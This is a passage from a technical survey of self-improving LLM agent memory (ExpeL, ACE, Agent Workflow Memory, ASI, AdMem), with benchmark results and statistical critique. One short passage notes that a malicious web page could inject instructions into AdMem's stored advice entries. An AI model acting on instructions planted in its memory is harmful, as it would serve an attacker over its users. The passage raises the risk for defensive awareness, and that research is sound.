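| ALFWorld | 54.5 | 59.0 | 79.1 |
| WebShop | 30 | 35 | 46 |
| WebArena, forum tasks | 8.0 | 21.8 | 47.1 |

On WebShop, ExpeL bought more fully correct products than ReAct, but its average score was 60.9, compared with ReAct's 66.4, so its failed attempts must have scored lower on average. After Reflexion-style retries, the agent without rules reached a 51% success rate, compared with 42% for the agent with ExpeL's rules. AutoGuide describes a run in which irrelevant rules confused the ExpeL agent and led it to the wrong actions. AutoGuide's own method shows the agent fewer rules, but those rules are also more specific than ExpeL's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of showing fewer. The method also needs extra model calls at every step.

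### When a model rewrites its own notes

A list of rules has to be updated as an agent gains experience. The simplest approach is to have a model rewrite the whole list after each task, but this can erase most of what the list contains. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this context collapse in *Agentic Context Engineering*. They tracked Dynamic Cheatsheet, a method that rewrites its notes in this way, on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, such as music and payment apps. After 60 updates, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next update, the model shortened the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent reached with no notes.

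Their own method, ACE, adds new items to the list without asking a model to rewrite it. One model call draws lessons from a trajectory, and another writes only the new items. An ordinary program then adds them and merges near-duplicates. Each item also has counters for how often the model marked it helpful or harmful. With DeepSeek-V3.1, ACE raised ReAct's average on AppWorld from 42.4% to 59.4%. On the standard test tasks, ACE completed 76.2%, compared with 67.3% for a version without these incremental updates and 63.7% for ReAct, so most of the gain on those tasks depended on the incremental updates.

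ExpeL falls in between, since it changes only a few rules at a time but can rewrite any of them with EDIT. (Some later versions differ, such as the one in *ExpHarness* (2026), which has a REMOVE operation in place of downvotes.) An experiment by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, suggests that EDIT is the riskier kind of change. They had GPT-5.4 update its notes after every puzzle in a stream based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver has to work out a rule for transforming coloured grids. They then restricted what each update could do.

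| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing notes | 43.2 |
| Only add notes | 50.0 |
| Add and delete notes | 64.0 |
| Only add notes, without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Keep the original trajectories, with no notes | 76.6 |

Rewriting notes hurt performance, but deleting them helped. Hiding the old notes also helped, probably because an early mistake could no longer influence later notes. Every version still did worse than keeping the original trajectories, since even the first summary loses information. This result suggests that ExpeL made a good decision in keeping its successful trajectories and retrieving them as examples.

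Repeated updates can also make a model fail at problems it could already solve. Zhang, Lin and colleagues chose 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without notes, and gave it the correct solutions to learn from. After repeated rounds of updates, it solved only about 54% of them. When it instead wrote its notes from all 19 solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The fall to 54% may overstate the damage, because they chose only puzzles the model had already solved. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, averaged over ten runs, accuracy was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass of updates and 38.5% after ten.

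Stronger models have the same problem. An agent running on GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes. With full control of its own notes, it peaked at 80%, then fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only one of four models to finish above its starting score, rising from 40% to 58% before falling to 48%.

### Finding out which rules help

A list that only grows can become too long to use. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that when a different model, MiniMax M2.1, wrote ACE's notes, the notes outgrew the context window and training had to stop early. ExpeL's lists had only 13 to 20 rules, but Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps learning may need to retrieve the relevant insights instead of reading all of them. Deletion by vote also leaves some repetition. Six of ExpeL's 15 WebShop rules give versions of the same advice, to select the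 right product options, although the prompt asked the model to downvote duplicates.

Models are also bad at judging which rules help. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Memory from Unstable Growth*, ran ACE three times in each of 11 settings and compared the agent's performance with and without the resulting lists. On AppWorld, Qwen3.8-27B scored 78.4 with no list. With three lists built from the same practice tasks in different orders, it scored 82.5, 58.9 and 30.0. In another setting, where the model learned only whether each task had passed, one list lowered the score by 69.6 points. On ALFWorld, however, the lists raised the average score from 74.9 to 89.7 for Qwen and from 50.6 to 84.3 for Gemma-4-31B.

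One harmful rule required the agent always to give a non-empty answer when finishing a task, but many AppWorld tasks require an action and no answer. With this and similar rules in the prompt, the agent gave an unwanted answer on 69.0% of those tasks, compared with 37.5% without them. The model had marked the rule helpful 123 times and never harmful. Every task ends with the same command, so the rule seemed relevant each time, and the model had no evidence of what would have happened without it. Across 81 groups of rules, the correlation between the model's helpful marks and the measured effect was only 0.21. ExpeL's votes depend on the same kind of judgement.

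As a remedy, Pham and colleagues propose testing the rules experimentally. On each practice task, a program randomly includes or omits each group of rules. It then estimates how much each group changes the success rate and drops the groups that lower it. It also compares the trimmed lists with the full lists and with no list, and keeps whichever scores best. Over 19 settings, this method averaged 66.9, compared with 55.5 for the full lists and 54.1 for no list. Nearly all of the gain came from testing whole lists, since building three lists and keeping the best one, or none if all three lowered the score, averaged 66.4.

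ExpeL depends on knowing which practice attempts succeeded. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that ACE raised accuracy at labelling terms in financial documents from 70.7% to 76.7% when it was given the correct answer after each example, but lowered it to 67.3% when it wasn't. Outside a benchmark, someone would often have to check the practice attempts by hand, once before the rules are written and again when they are tested.

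## Agent Workflow Memory: reusing routines from past tasks

ExpeL gives an agent general advice and complete records of past successes. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM) falls between the two by storing the steps of recurring sub-tasks, such as searching for a product or looking up an order. Wang and colleagues developed AWM for websites, where many different requests start with the same few clicks.

### What a workflow contains

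A workflow has a description of its purpose and a series of steps. Each step contains a sentence about the current page, the reasoning for the next action, and the action, written as a command. If a user asks who placed order 0130 and the agent finds the answer, a model can turn the trajectory into a workflow for finding an order by its number. In the last step, the page shows order {id}, the reasoning is that the agent has found the order and can finish, and the action is `stop()`.

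The curly brackets mark a placeholder. The extraction prompt instructs the model to find sequences of at least two actions that recur across tasks, and to replace specific values with descriptive names. A request to buy dry cat food on Amazon and deliver it to a particular address will rarely come up twice, but product searches recur. The workflow therefore covers only the search, with "{product-name}" in place of the cat food in the trajectory.

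### Two ways to fill the memory

The offline version needs completed examples, such as recordings of people using a website. A program puts all the examples from one site into a single prompt, and a model extracts the workflows once. The agent then has the same workflows in its prompt for every new task on that site.

The online version starts with no examples and learns as it works through a stream of tasks.

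1. The agent attempts a task, with any workflows collected so far in its prompt.
2. A language model judges whether the attempt succeeded.
3. If the verdict is success, a model extracts one or more workflows from the trajectory.
4. A program adds them to the prompt for the next task.

The agent attempts each task only once, so it doesn't need the resets that Reflexion depends on. Every attempt counts towards its score, and a workflow can help only with later tasks. Wang and colleagues kept a separate memory for each website, with an average of about seven workflows in each. On WebArena, judging attempts and extracting workflows added about 11% to the tokens the agent used to choose its actions.

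### From finding a place to finding its zip code

On WebArena's map site, an early workflow for finding a place later grew into a longer one. In simplified form, the two are:

```
Find a place by its name
    type {location} into the search box
    click the search button

Get the zip code of a place
    type {location} into the search box
    click the search button
    find the zip code in the search results
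    tell the user the zip code is {zip-code}
```

The agent gets the first workflow from early tasks that involve showing a place on the map. When a later task requires finding a zip code, the agent follows that workflow's two steps and works out the rest itself. The judge accepts the attempt, and the extraction model writes the longer workflow. This workflow repeats the earlier steps instead of referring to them, so the agent can follow it without looking anything up.

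Wang and colleagues call this a snowball effect. On the map tasks, AWM's lead over an agent without workflows grew to 22.5 points after about 40 tasks and then levelled off.

A test on Mind2Web gives less support to the idea that complex workflows need simple ones first. In the 2025 version of the paper, AWM got 45.7% of steps right when the tasks ran from easy to hard, 45.6% from hard to easy and 45.9% in random order. If simple workflows were an important foundation, starting with easy tasks should have helped. However, each site had fewer than 20 tasks, which left little opportunity for workflows to build on earlier ones.

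### Results on WebArena

These results date from 2024 and are now mostly of historical interest. The first version of the paper lists GPT-4 as the underlying model, while the published version lists GPT-4o. BrowserGym is a software framework for web agents. SteP is an agent with 14 workflows that human experts wrote for WebArena.

| Agent | Success rate (%) | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserGym, same page input as AWM | 15.0 | 7.9 |
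| BrowserGym, as published | 23.5 | – |
| SteP, human-written workflows | 33.0 | – |
| AWM | 35.5 | 5.9 |

The published BrowserGym agent also read each page's HTML code, whereas AWM read only a text outline. The agent that scored 15.0% is therefore the closer comparison. Its overall score is probably too low, though, because it scored between 14.8% and 25.5% on the five individual sites, and above 17% on four of them. AWM still beat it by at least 12.8 percentage points on every site.

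AWM's lead over SteP is about 20 of the 812 tasks and could be due to chance. SteP's human-written workflows did better on the shop and the forum, while AWM did better on the map and the store-management system. Even so, matching expert-written workflows without human help was a strong result.

AWM took its judge from *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used it to tell a Reflexion agent when to retry. That agent completed 20.2% of WebArena tasks, taking 46.7 steps per task. The two agents differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that a judge's verdict can be more useful for later tasks than for retrying the same one.

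AWM's workflows also helped with tasks that were not near copies of earlier ones. WebArena builds several tasks from each template, so Wang and colleagues tested this by keeping only one task per template, 197 in all. AWM completed 33.2% of them and the agent without workflows completed 20.5%, a difference of about 25 tasks.

### Better steps, but few more completed tasks

In Mind2Web, an agent predicts each action in a recording. The baseline is MindAct, which Deng and colleagues introduced with the dataset. The table gives results with GPT-4 in percent, and each cell lists the baseline, offline AWM and online AWM, in that order.

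| Test tasks | Steps correct | Whole tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar sites | 36.2 / 45.1 / 43.6 | 2.0 / 4.8 / 4.0 |
| New websites | 30.1 / 33.7 / 33.9 | 2.0 / 2.3 / 1.6 |
| New domains | 18.6 / 32.6 / 35.5 | 1.0 / 0.7 / 1.7 |

The 24.6% improvement in the paper's abstract is the relative rise in correct steps from 36.2% to 45.1%, although the conclusion calls it a rise in task success. Whole-task success rose by only 2.8 points. The scores imply a test set of about 250 tasks, so AWM completed about twelve and the baseline about five, a difference that could be chance. On new websites and domains, whole-task success hardly changed. (The published version's main table raises the baseline on new domains to 26.4% of steps and 2.0% of tasks, but its appendix keeps the old figures. With the higher baseline, online AWM's gain there falls from 16.9 points to 9.1.)

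This gap matters because users usually need the whole task done. In an average task of 7.3 steps, the baseline gets about 4.7 steps wrong and AWM about 4.0, so the improvement rarely leaves a task with no errors. By the earlier formula for error-free runs, an agent needs 91% accuracy per step to complete half of its seven-step tasks and 99.3% to complete half of its hundred-step tasks.

AWM's gain in completed tasks was much larger on WebArena than on Mind2Web. Agents can recover from a mistake on WebArena but not on Mind2Web, so the WebArena result is better evidence that workflows help agents finish tasks.

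AWM mainly helped the agent choose the right element on the page. With AWM, the agent was slightly worse than the baseline at choosing what to do with that element. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent sometimes followed a workflow when the page required a different action.

### Does it matter how a workflow is written?

Wang and colleagues tested whether extraction by a model was necessary by replacing it with simple rules. A program grouped past trajectories by their sequence of action types, such as click, click, type, and kept one from each group. On WebArena, it also kept only one trajectory per template. It then deleted invalid commands and stored the rest with the specific values still in place.

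This worked just as well on WebArena, where the agent completed 35.6% of tasks with the rule-based workflows and 35.5% with the extracted ones. It took slightly more steps with the rule-based workflows, 6.3 instead of 5.9. Splitting trajectories into general routines, the central idea of AWM, therefore didn't improve the agent's success rate there. Most of the benefit seems to have come from showing the agent its past successes in some form. This fits the finding by Zhang, Lin and colleagues that original trajectories can be more useful than notes about them.

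On Mind2Web, the extracted workflows did help more than the rule-based ones. With them, the agent got 45.1% of steps right and completed 4.8% of tasks, compared with 43.4% and 2.0% with the rule-based workflows. Wang and colleagues think the complete examples in the rule-based workflows led the agent to pick elements similar to those in the examples.

Writing the actions in plain English instead of as commands made little difference. Adding filtered HTML to each step's page description lowered the share of steps GPT-3.5 got right from 34.6% to 32.9%. The filtered HTML was missing the correct element 47% of the time. Combining offline and online workflows did not help either. With both sets, GPT-4 completed only 1.6% of new tasks on familiar sites.

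The quality of the extraction model matters too, as it did for ExpeL. Shah, Veerendranath and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Pre-Conditions for Memory-Learning Agents*, found that AWM barely helped agents running on open Llama and DeepSeek-R1 models. When the agents used workflows that a strong GPT model had written, their success rose by between 64% and 87%.

### Workflows from misjudged attempts

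Online AWM learns from any trajectory the judge accepts. Wang and colleagues report that some of these were wrong and led to incorrect workflows, which made the agent worse. This may be why online AWM did slightly worse on familiar Mind2Web sites than offline AWM, which learned from correct human examples there.

Pan and colleagues found that their best judge agreed with WebArena's own checks on 82.1% of attempts. That sounds good, but the agent they tested succeeded on only 15.6% of tasks, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 84.4% of the time. What matters for AWM is how many of the accepted attempts are real successes. If a judge is right 82% of the time on successes and failures alike, the share of accepted attempts that actually failed is

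0.18(1 − s) / (0.82s + 0.18(1 − s)),

where s is the agent's success rate. With s at 15.6%, more than half of the accepted attempts would be failures. At AWM's 35.5%, the share would be about 29%. A weak agent therefore fills its memory with more bad examples, even with the same judge.

AWM can work despite so many false successes because a failed attempt often contains good routines. An agent that finds the right order but misreads the customer's name has still shown how to find an order. A mistake in the routine does more harm, because the agent may repeat it in every similar task.

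AWM also learns nothing from attempts that the judge rejects. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) criticises it for having no way to learn from failures, recoveries or inefficient runs. Its workflows list steps that worked before but don't cover what to do when one of them fails.

### When a fixed routine meets a pop-up

An agent reads an ordinary workflow as advice and still chooses every action itself. Wang and colleagues also tried turning workflows into functions that the agent could call as single actions. For example, calling `login(username, password)` would click the username box, type the name, click the password box, type the password and press the button.

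On Mind2Web, adding these functions raised the share of correct steps from 45.1% to 46.4%, but the share of completed tasks fell from 4.8% to 3.6%, a difference of about three tasks. The agent called a function in only 18.5% of tasks. Newer agents use stored routines more often. In tests with GPT-5 on WebArena, *WebXSkill* (2026) reports that agents used them in 37.7% and 33.1% of tasks with two earlier methods, and in 70.8% with its own.

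A fixed function can fail at a task like booking a flight. When a user types "New York" as the destination, the site may open a list of nearby airports. A function that runs the whole booking in one go has to choose an airport before the list appears, so it can't respond to the options listed.

An ordinary text workflow handles this better. AWM's workflow for entering flight locations includes a click on "{best-popup-option}", a placeholder the agent fills in after it sees the list. A function saves steps by running its actions without checking the page between them, so it misses the pop-up.

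### Testing routines before storing them

Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, tried to make callable routines more reliable by testing them first. Their method, agent skill induction (ASI), stores the routines as short Python programs. The paper shares three authors with AWM.

Suppose a user asks how many of a store's reviews contain the word "satisfied". The agent opens the reviews page, searches for the word and answers "2". A model then writes two functions from this trajectory, one to open the page and one to search it, and rewrites the trajectory to use them.

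Next, a program cuts off everything after the last function call, including the answer. Otherwise the test would end with the right answer even if the functions had failed. The program runs the remaining steps on the website, and the agent finishes the task from there. A function enters the library only if the judge accepts the new attempt, the attempt uses at least one new function, and every function call changes the page.

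ASI's test was strict, and its programs passed 15.6% of the time, whereas AWM added workflows 31.4% of the time. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an agent without memory completed 32.7% of WebArena tasks, AWM 36.3% and ASI 40.4%. ASI also took fewer steps, averaging 5.0 per task compared with 5.9 for AWM and 5.6 without memory. AWM's gain was far smaller here than with GPT-4, probably because the newer model could already do much of what the workflows described.

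Unlike AWM, ASI tests its routines and makes them callable. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues ran four versions on the shopping site to separate the effects of these two changes.

| How the agent receives the routines | Tested first? | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | No | 32.6 |
| Programs in the prompt | Yes | 36.4 |
| Text in the prompt | Yes | 39.0 |
| Programs it can call | Yes | 40.1 |

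Testing seems to account for most of the gain. Text routines scored 6.4 points higher when a program had tested them, while making them callable added only 1.1 points. Programs in the prompt did worse than text because the agent tried to call them, which it couldn't do in that version.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The table's score for untested text is the same as the agent's score without any memory, but the paper's main results give AWM 34.8% on this site. Compared with that figure, testing adds only 4.2 points. The scores are consistent with a set of 187 tasks, so the gain is eight tasks over the main result or twelve over the table's score.

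The tested routines were also better written. One of AWM's text workflows mixed searching for a product with adding it to a wish list. Three workflows for the same shop gave the search box different ID numbers (621, 565 and 473), so an agent that copied one could easily type in the wrong place. ASI's search function takes the ID number as an input. So some of the gain may come from clearer routines rather than from testing them.

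ASI's tests can still miss errors because they rely on the same kind of language-model judge as AWM, and that judge can be wrong both times. Testing also requires repeating part of the task, which is harmless for a search but could place a second order on a real shopping site.

### Longer tasks

Callable routines helped more when tasks were long and repetitive. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues wrote requests that combined several jobs, such as adding five products to a cart or checking five customers' details, and gave partial credit for each job. Averaged over the five sites, the agent without memory earned 41% of the credit in 24.5 steps, AWM 59% in 20.6 steps, and ASI 80% in 15.0 steps.

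In one task, a user who had moved wanted to change their billing and shipping addresses. The agent without memory strayed from the task and reached its 50-step limit. AWM finished in 27 steps. ASI finished in four because its functions opened the address settings and filled in the forms.

An agent that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to make a mistake, as long as the functions work. However, the tasks gave ASI an advantage because they repeated jobs that its functions covered. ASI would help much less on a long task made up of unfamiliar jobs.

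### When the website changes

A stored routine depends on a website staying much the same. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues tested routines from WebArena's sites on similar real sites, using ten simple requests for each pair of sites. ASI's product search worked on the retailer Target's website, but its sorting function was written for a drop-down menu, and Target opens a sidebar instead. Agents usually detected such mismatches and avoided the function. ASI was faster than AWM on the real sites, but its success rate was not significantly higher.

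Later studies found larger problems. *Beyond Domains* (2026) reports that agents reused stored programs much less on new websites than on new tasks, and even less in new domains. Outside the web, AWM's effect varies widely. It ranged from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 20.0 points in *SkillGLoW* (2026), and AWM solved fewer tasks than plain ReAct in *AdMem* (2026).

Updates can make old routines unreliable even on the same site. In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) tested agents on newer versions of GitLab, the code-hosting software used in WebArena. Memory methods, including AWM, scored 10.6 to 14.4 points lower with memories from the old version than with fresh ones.

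Pop-ups caused an even larger drop in *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026), which tested three recent models and added windows that blocked the page until the agent dealt with them. AWM's success rate fell from 50.1% to 22.5%, and ASI's from 53.7% to 24.4%. The main comparison did not include an agent without stored routines, so some of the drop may reflect how hard pop-ups are for any agent.

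Across all conditions, ASI scored 36.3% and AWM 35.3%, so the benefit of tested programs nearly disappeared. ASI's agents called a stored function only 0.16 times per task on average, which gave the programs little chance to help. Testing a routine before storing it also can't show whether it will still work after the site changes.

El Hattami and colleagues address this by rechecking routines during use. Their system stores each step as written instructions and, where past runs support it, as code. A program checks that the page is in the expected state before and after the code runs. If a check fails, the agent falls back on the written instructions for that step. With memories from the old version of GitLab, the system scored within two points of its score with fresh memories.

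## The AdMem experiment: workflow memory against no memory

AWM became known for its results on websites, where it more than doubled the success rate of a comparable agent without workflows. *AdMem*, a workshop paper from November 2026, compared it with a ReAct agent that had no memory of earlier tasks, in eight settings, most of them very different from websites. AWM solved fewer tasks than the ReAct agent. The researchers also tested their own memory system, also called AdMem, which solved more tasks than either of them.

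### Eight domains

The 707 tasks come from *AgentBoard* by Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a benchmark that adapts existing environments for language agents. Three of the eight domains are ALFWorld, WebShop and the science game ScienceWorld. BabyAI is a grid of rooms in which the agent finds and moves objects. Jericho is a set of 20 text adventure games, which Ma and colleagues shortened to at most 15 sub-goals each. PDDL, named after the language that defines its problems, has 60 problems from four planning games, such as stacking blocks or mixing cocktails. In the last two domains, the agent answers questions by querying a database, which holds academic papers in one domain and weather records in the other.

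In each domain, the agent attempted each task once, in sequence. AWM and AdMem kept their memories from one task to the next. Every method ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature zero, with at most 30 environment steps per task. The table gives the number of tasks each method solved.

| Domain | Tasks | ReAct | AWM | AdMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 134 | 66 | 63 | 85 |
| BabyAI | 112 | 109 | 104 | 112 |
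| Jericho | 20 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| PDDL | 60 | 20 | 26 | 46 |
| Academic database | 20 | 14 | 11 | 19 |
| Weather database | 20 | 12 | 5 | 15 |
| WebShop | 251 | 106 | 73 | 104 |
| ScienceWorld | 90 | 53 | 28 | 51 |
| Total | 707 | 388 | 312 | 441 |

AWM beat ReAct only in PDDL, where it solved 43.3% of the problems and ReAct solved 33.3%. It did worse in the other seven domains and solved 76 fewer tasks overall. WebShop and ScienceWorld account for 58 of that difference, while in ALFWorld, BabyAI and the academic database AWM lost by five tasks or fewer.

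AgentBoard also scores how far an agent gets on each task, from 0 to 1. On WebShop, AWM's average progress was 0.70 and ReAct's was 0.75, a small difference considering that AWM failed 33 more tasks. In many of its failures, the agent therefore probably bought roughly the right product but got a detail wrong.

### Which differences could be chance?

Fisher's exact test gives the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if two methods were equally good. Over all 707 tasks, that probability is 0.00007 for AWM's loss to ReAct and 0.005 for AdMem's lead over ReAct. McNemar's test is more suitable because the methods faced the same tasks. It counts only the tasks that one agent solved and the other failed. The researchers had not recorded which tasks the baselines solved, so they calculated the least favourable result that the totals allow. This gave probabilities of 0.005 for AWM's loss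 and 0.03 for AdMem's lead.

Both tests assume that tasks are independent. That is doubtful for an agent with a memory, because one bad entry can cause several failures. *AdMem* reports that AWM's loss would stop being significant only if dependence between tasks made the variance at least 4.2 times as large as the test assumes. The paper gives no such figure for AdMem's overall lead, but the same calculation gives about 2.1. The evidence that AWM hurt performance is therefore stronger than the evidence that AdMem improved it.

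AdMem's lead over ReAct also depends heavily on PDDL, where AdMem solved 46 problems and ReAct solved 20. This is the only difference that stays significant after correcting for testing eight domains. The ALFWorld lead has a p-value of 0.03 before the correction and is not significant after it. Across the other seven domains, AdMem solved 27 more tasks than ReAct out of 647, which could be due to chance.

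The paper doesn't test AWM's losses domain by domain. Fisher's test on the counts in the table shows clear losses only on WebShop and ScienceWorld. The researchers cite AWM's six-problem lead in PDDL as evidence that they set it up correctly, but that lead could easily be chance. Even so, a poor set-up is unlikely to fully explain the losses, since the Evo-Memory benchmark, which they cite, also found AWM below ReAct on most models.

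### Why a stored routine might hurt

The researchers blame the workflows AWM stores. If a sequence of steps worked only by luck, or relied on something true of just one task, AWM stores it the same way it stores a sound routine. It has no rule for deleting workflows, so the agent may keep using a bad one for the rest of the run. Even a sound workflow can do harm if it doesn't apply to the current task, because it distracts the model. The researchers add that consecutive tasks on a website share the same pages, whereas most AgentBoard domains are less regular.

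If this is right, AWM should do best where tasks have the most in common, and the results in two domains fit this. AWM did better than ReAct on the 60 PDDL problems, which come from only four games. In Jericho, where the games take place in different fictional worlds with about 150 possible actions, AWM solved two games and ReAct solved eight.

WebShop fits this explanation less well. Although each task involves a different product, as the paper points out, the shop always works the same way, with only two kinds of action (searching and clicking). It is also a website, the setting AWM was designed for. The weather questions all use the same set of tools, yet AWM solved only 5 of 20. ALFWorld has only six types of task, and AWM brought no improvement there. A lack of shared structure can't explain these results. On WebShop, a workflow may have led the agent to buy too early, which would fit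 the near misses, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't print any of AWM's workflows.

On ScienceWorld, the agent may have followed routines for the opposite task. A request to heat tin until it melts looks much like a request to cool tin until it solidifies. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *STRATA* that an agent with an ordinary list of past experiences scored −100 on one group of ScienceWorld tasks that an agent without memory solved. In their own system, linking opposite procedures and warning the agent not to confuse them raised the average score on 23 tasks from 78.7 to 96.7.

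### Agents copy what they remember

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied how bad memories spread. They ran three agents on long streams of tasks. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on a network. Before each task, a program retrieved one to four similar past tasks with their stored outputs. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, even if the stored output was wrong. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following.

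The table shows percentage success rates with GPT-4o mini. Where the agent deleted entries, it removed those that had been used at least five times with poor results.

| What the memory keeps | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of correct examples | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Attempts a language model accepts | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
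| The same, with deletion | 32.0 | 34.0 | 53.1 |
| Attempts that match the true answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |
| The same, with deletion | 42.7 | 51.8 | 67.7 |

Storing every attempt did worse than using a fixed set of correct examples, although the difference on network attacks was tiny. To measure how far errors spread, Xiong and colleagues also ran the driving agent with its stored outputs replaced by correct ones. The ordinary agent fell behind this version immediately, and the gap kept widening when the agent stored every attempt. The agent copies an error and stores the result, which it may then copy again.

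This supports the claim that unsound routines do lasting damage. But AWM stores only attempts that a language model judges successful. In the table, that rule did better than the fixed examples on health records, almost the same on network attacks and worse on driving. From these results alone, one would expect AWM to help in some domains and hurt in others, but it did worse than no memory in seven out of eight.

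Deletion also had mixed results. It helped all three agents when the true answer determined which entries to delete. When a language model judged them instead, deletion lowered the network score by more than seven points, and Xiong and colleagues suggest that such a judge sometimes removes useful examples. This is a concern for AdMem, which also relies on a language model's judgement. A simpler rule, which deleted entries that the program had not retrieved recently, shrank the health-records memory from 1,881 entries to 379 and lowered accuracy by only about one point.

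Other studies also disagree about how much an agent should keep. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent scored lower with a store that grew to 269 workflows than with one limited to 201. But *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) reports that coding agents did better on average with larger memories from more kinds of tasks, although misapplied procedures caused some failures. Entries can also go out of date. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested four ways of storing experience, including notes and reusable scripts, and in all four, outdated experience lost much of the benefit that valid experience brought.

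### How AdMem scores its own advice

AdMem stores advice about individual actions and keeps adjusting its estimate of how useful each piece is.

1. Before acting, the agent writes what it expects to happen. Suppose it is standing at a countertop with a dirty knife and tries to clean it, expecting a clean knife.
2. A critic, which is a separate call to the same model, compares the result with the expectation. The critic gives a score of 1 if the result met the expectation and advanced the task, and 0 otherwise. Here nothing happens, so the score is 0.
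3. The critic writes an entry describing the situation, the action, the result and what to do differently, such as going to the sink first. The entry starts with a utility of 1, the maximum.
4. Before each later action, a program multiplies every entry's utility by the similarity between its situation and the current one. It adds up to three of the highest-ranked entries to the prompt.
5. When the critic scores that action, the program raises or lowers the utilities of the entries it retrieved.
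6. The program merges entries that it almost always retrieves together and deletes those it rarely retrieves.

The agent can also set itself sub-goals. When it closes one, the critic judges the plan for it, and the model then shortens the record by summarizing that sub-goal's steps.

Most similar systems score memories by the outcome of the whole task. *RoMeRL* (2026) gives the usual rule as Q ← Q + α(r − Q), where Q is a memory's utility, r is the reward for the task and α is a step size. The program applies this rule to every memory it retrieved during the task. *When to Forget* (2026) instead counts how often tasks succeed after a program retrieves a given memory. With either method, the score for good advice falls if the agent later fails for another reason. AdMem avoids this by scoring each action separately, and it doesn't need a reward from the environment. But a sensible search that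 finds nothing may still score 0, because the agent expected to find something.

Storing advice this way also creates a security risk. The critic reads text from the environment, so a malicious web page could insert its own instructions into an entry, and that entry would start with the maximum utility. The researchers describe this risk but did not test any attacks.

### Dividing the credit

When an action succeeds after the agent has read several entries, any of them may have helped. AdMem handles this with a formula called a noisy-OR. Let qᵢ be the chance that entry i helps, which is its utility times its similarity, and let p₀ be the chance that the action would succeed without any memory. Then

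P(success) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)…

The action fails only if none of these possible causes works. If p₀ is 0 and two entries have chances of 0.4 and 0.3 of helping, the chance of success is 1 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.58. If the action succeeds, the chance that the first entry helped is 0.4/0.58, or about 69%, and the chance that the second helped is about 52%. These add up to more than 100% because both may have helped. If the action fails, the formula implies that neither helped, so both utilities fall.

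In the experiment, the researchers set p₀ to 0, assuming that no action could succeed without advice. This assumption is false, since ReAct solved 388 tasks without advice, and the researchers acknowledge that it gives entries too much credit for successes. If p₀ were 0.5 in the example, the chance that the first entry had helped would fall from 69% to 51%.

The utilities also changed very slowly. Under the paper's update rule and settings, the utility of an entry with a similarity of 0.8 would fall from 1 to 0.5 only after about 250 failed actions in a row. AdMem could delete an entry only after 500 rounds of retrieval, and a domain of 20 tasks has at most 600 environment steps, plus some planning turns. Deletion can therefore have had little effect in the small domains, and AdMem probably chose most of its entries by similarity.

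Similarity may be a poor guide to usefulness. In *MemCredit*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed decisions in ALFWorld from the same state with and without a single memory. The memory made no measurable difference in 86.9% of 1,041 comparisons, and the correlation between similarity and usefulness was −0.011. These memories came from earlier in the same task, so the result may not apply fully to AdMem. AdMem also credits or blames every entry it retrieves, whether or not the agent used it. *Live-Evo* (2026) addresses this by running each task a second time without the retrieved advice and adjusting the weights by the difference.

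### What happens without the planning tools

The researchers tested parts of AdMem separately on Jericho's 20 games. They also ran the versions with long-term memory through the same games two more times without clearing the memory. The table shows how many games each version solved.

| Version | First pass | Second pass | Third pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 8 | – | – |
| Planning tools only | 8 | – | – |
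| Long-term memory only | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Full AdMem | 9 | 10 | 12 |

Long-term memory on its own solved half as many games as ReAct, and it was still behind after three passes. The June 2026 version of *AdMem* described this as an early dip in performance, but the November version concludes that the memory was harmful in this domain when used alone.

This result weakens the researchers' explanation for AWM's losses. They argue that AWM failed because it couldn't score or remove its entries. But the memory-only agent had the critic's advice and the utilities, and still did worse than the agent without memory. AdMem beat ReAct only when it also had tools for planning and managing sub-goals.

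On the first pass, the full system solved only one more game than ReAct, which had just one pass. The full system rose to 12 games on the third pass, but by then it had already played every game twice. The rise therefore shows that it improved with practice on the same games, much like a Reflexion agent, not that its lessons carried over to new ones. With so few games, even the third-pass gap between the full system and memory alone, 12 games to 6, could be chance (p = 0.11).

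The researchers didn't run this comparison on PDDL, where AdMem gained most. PDDL tests planning, so much of that gain may have come from the planning tools rather than from memory.

### One run on one model

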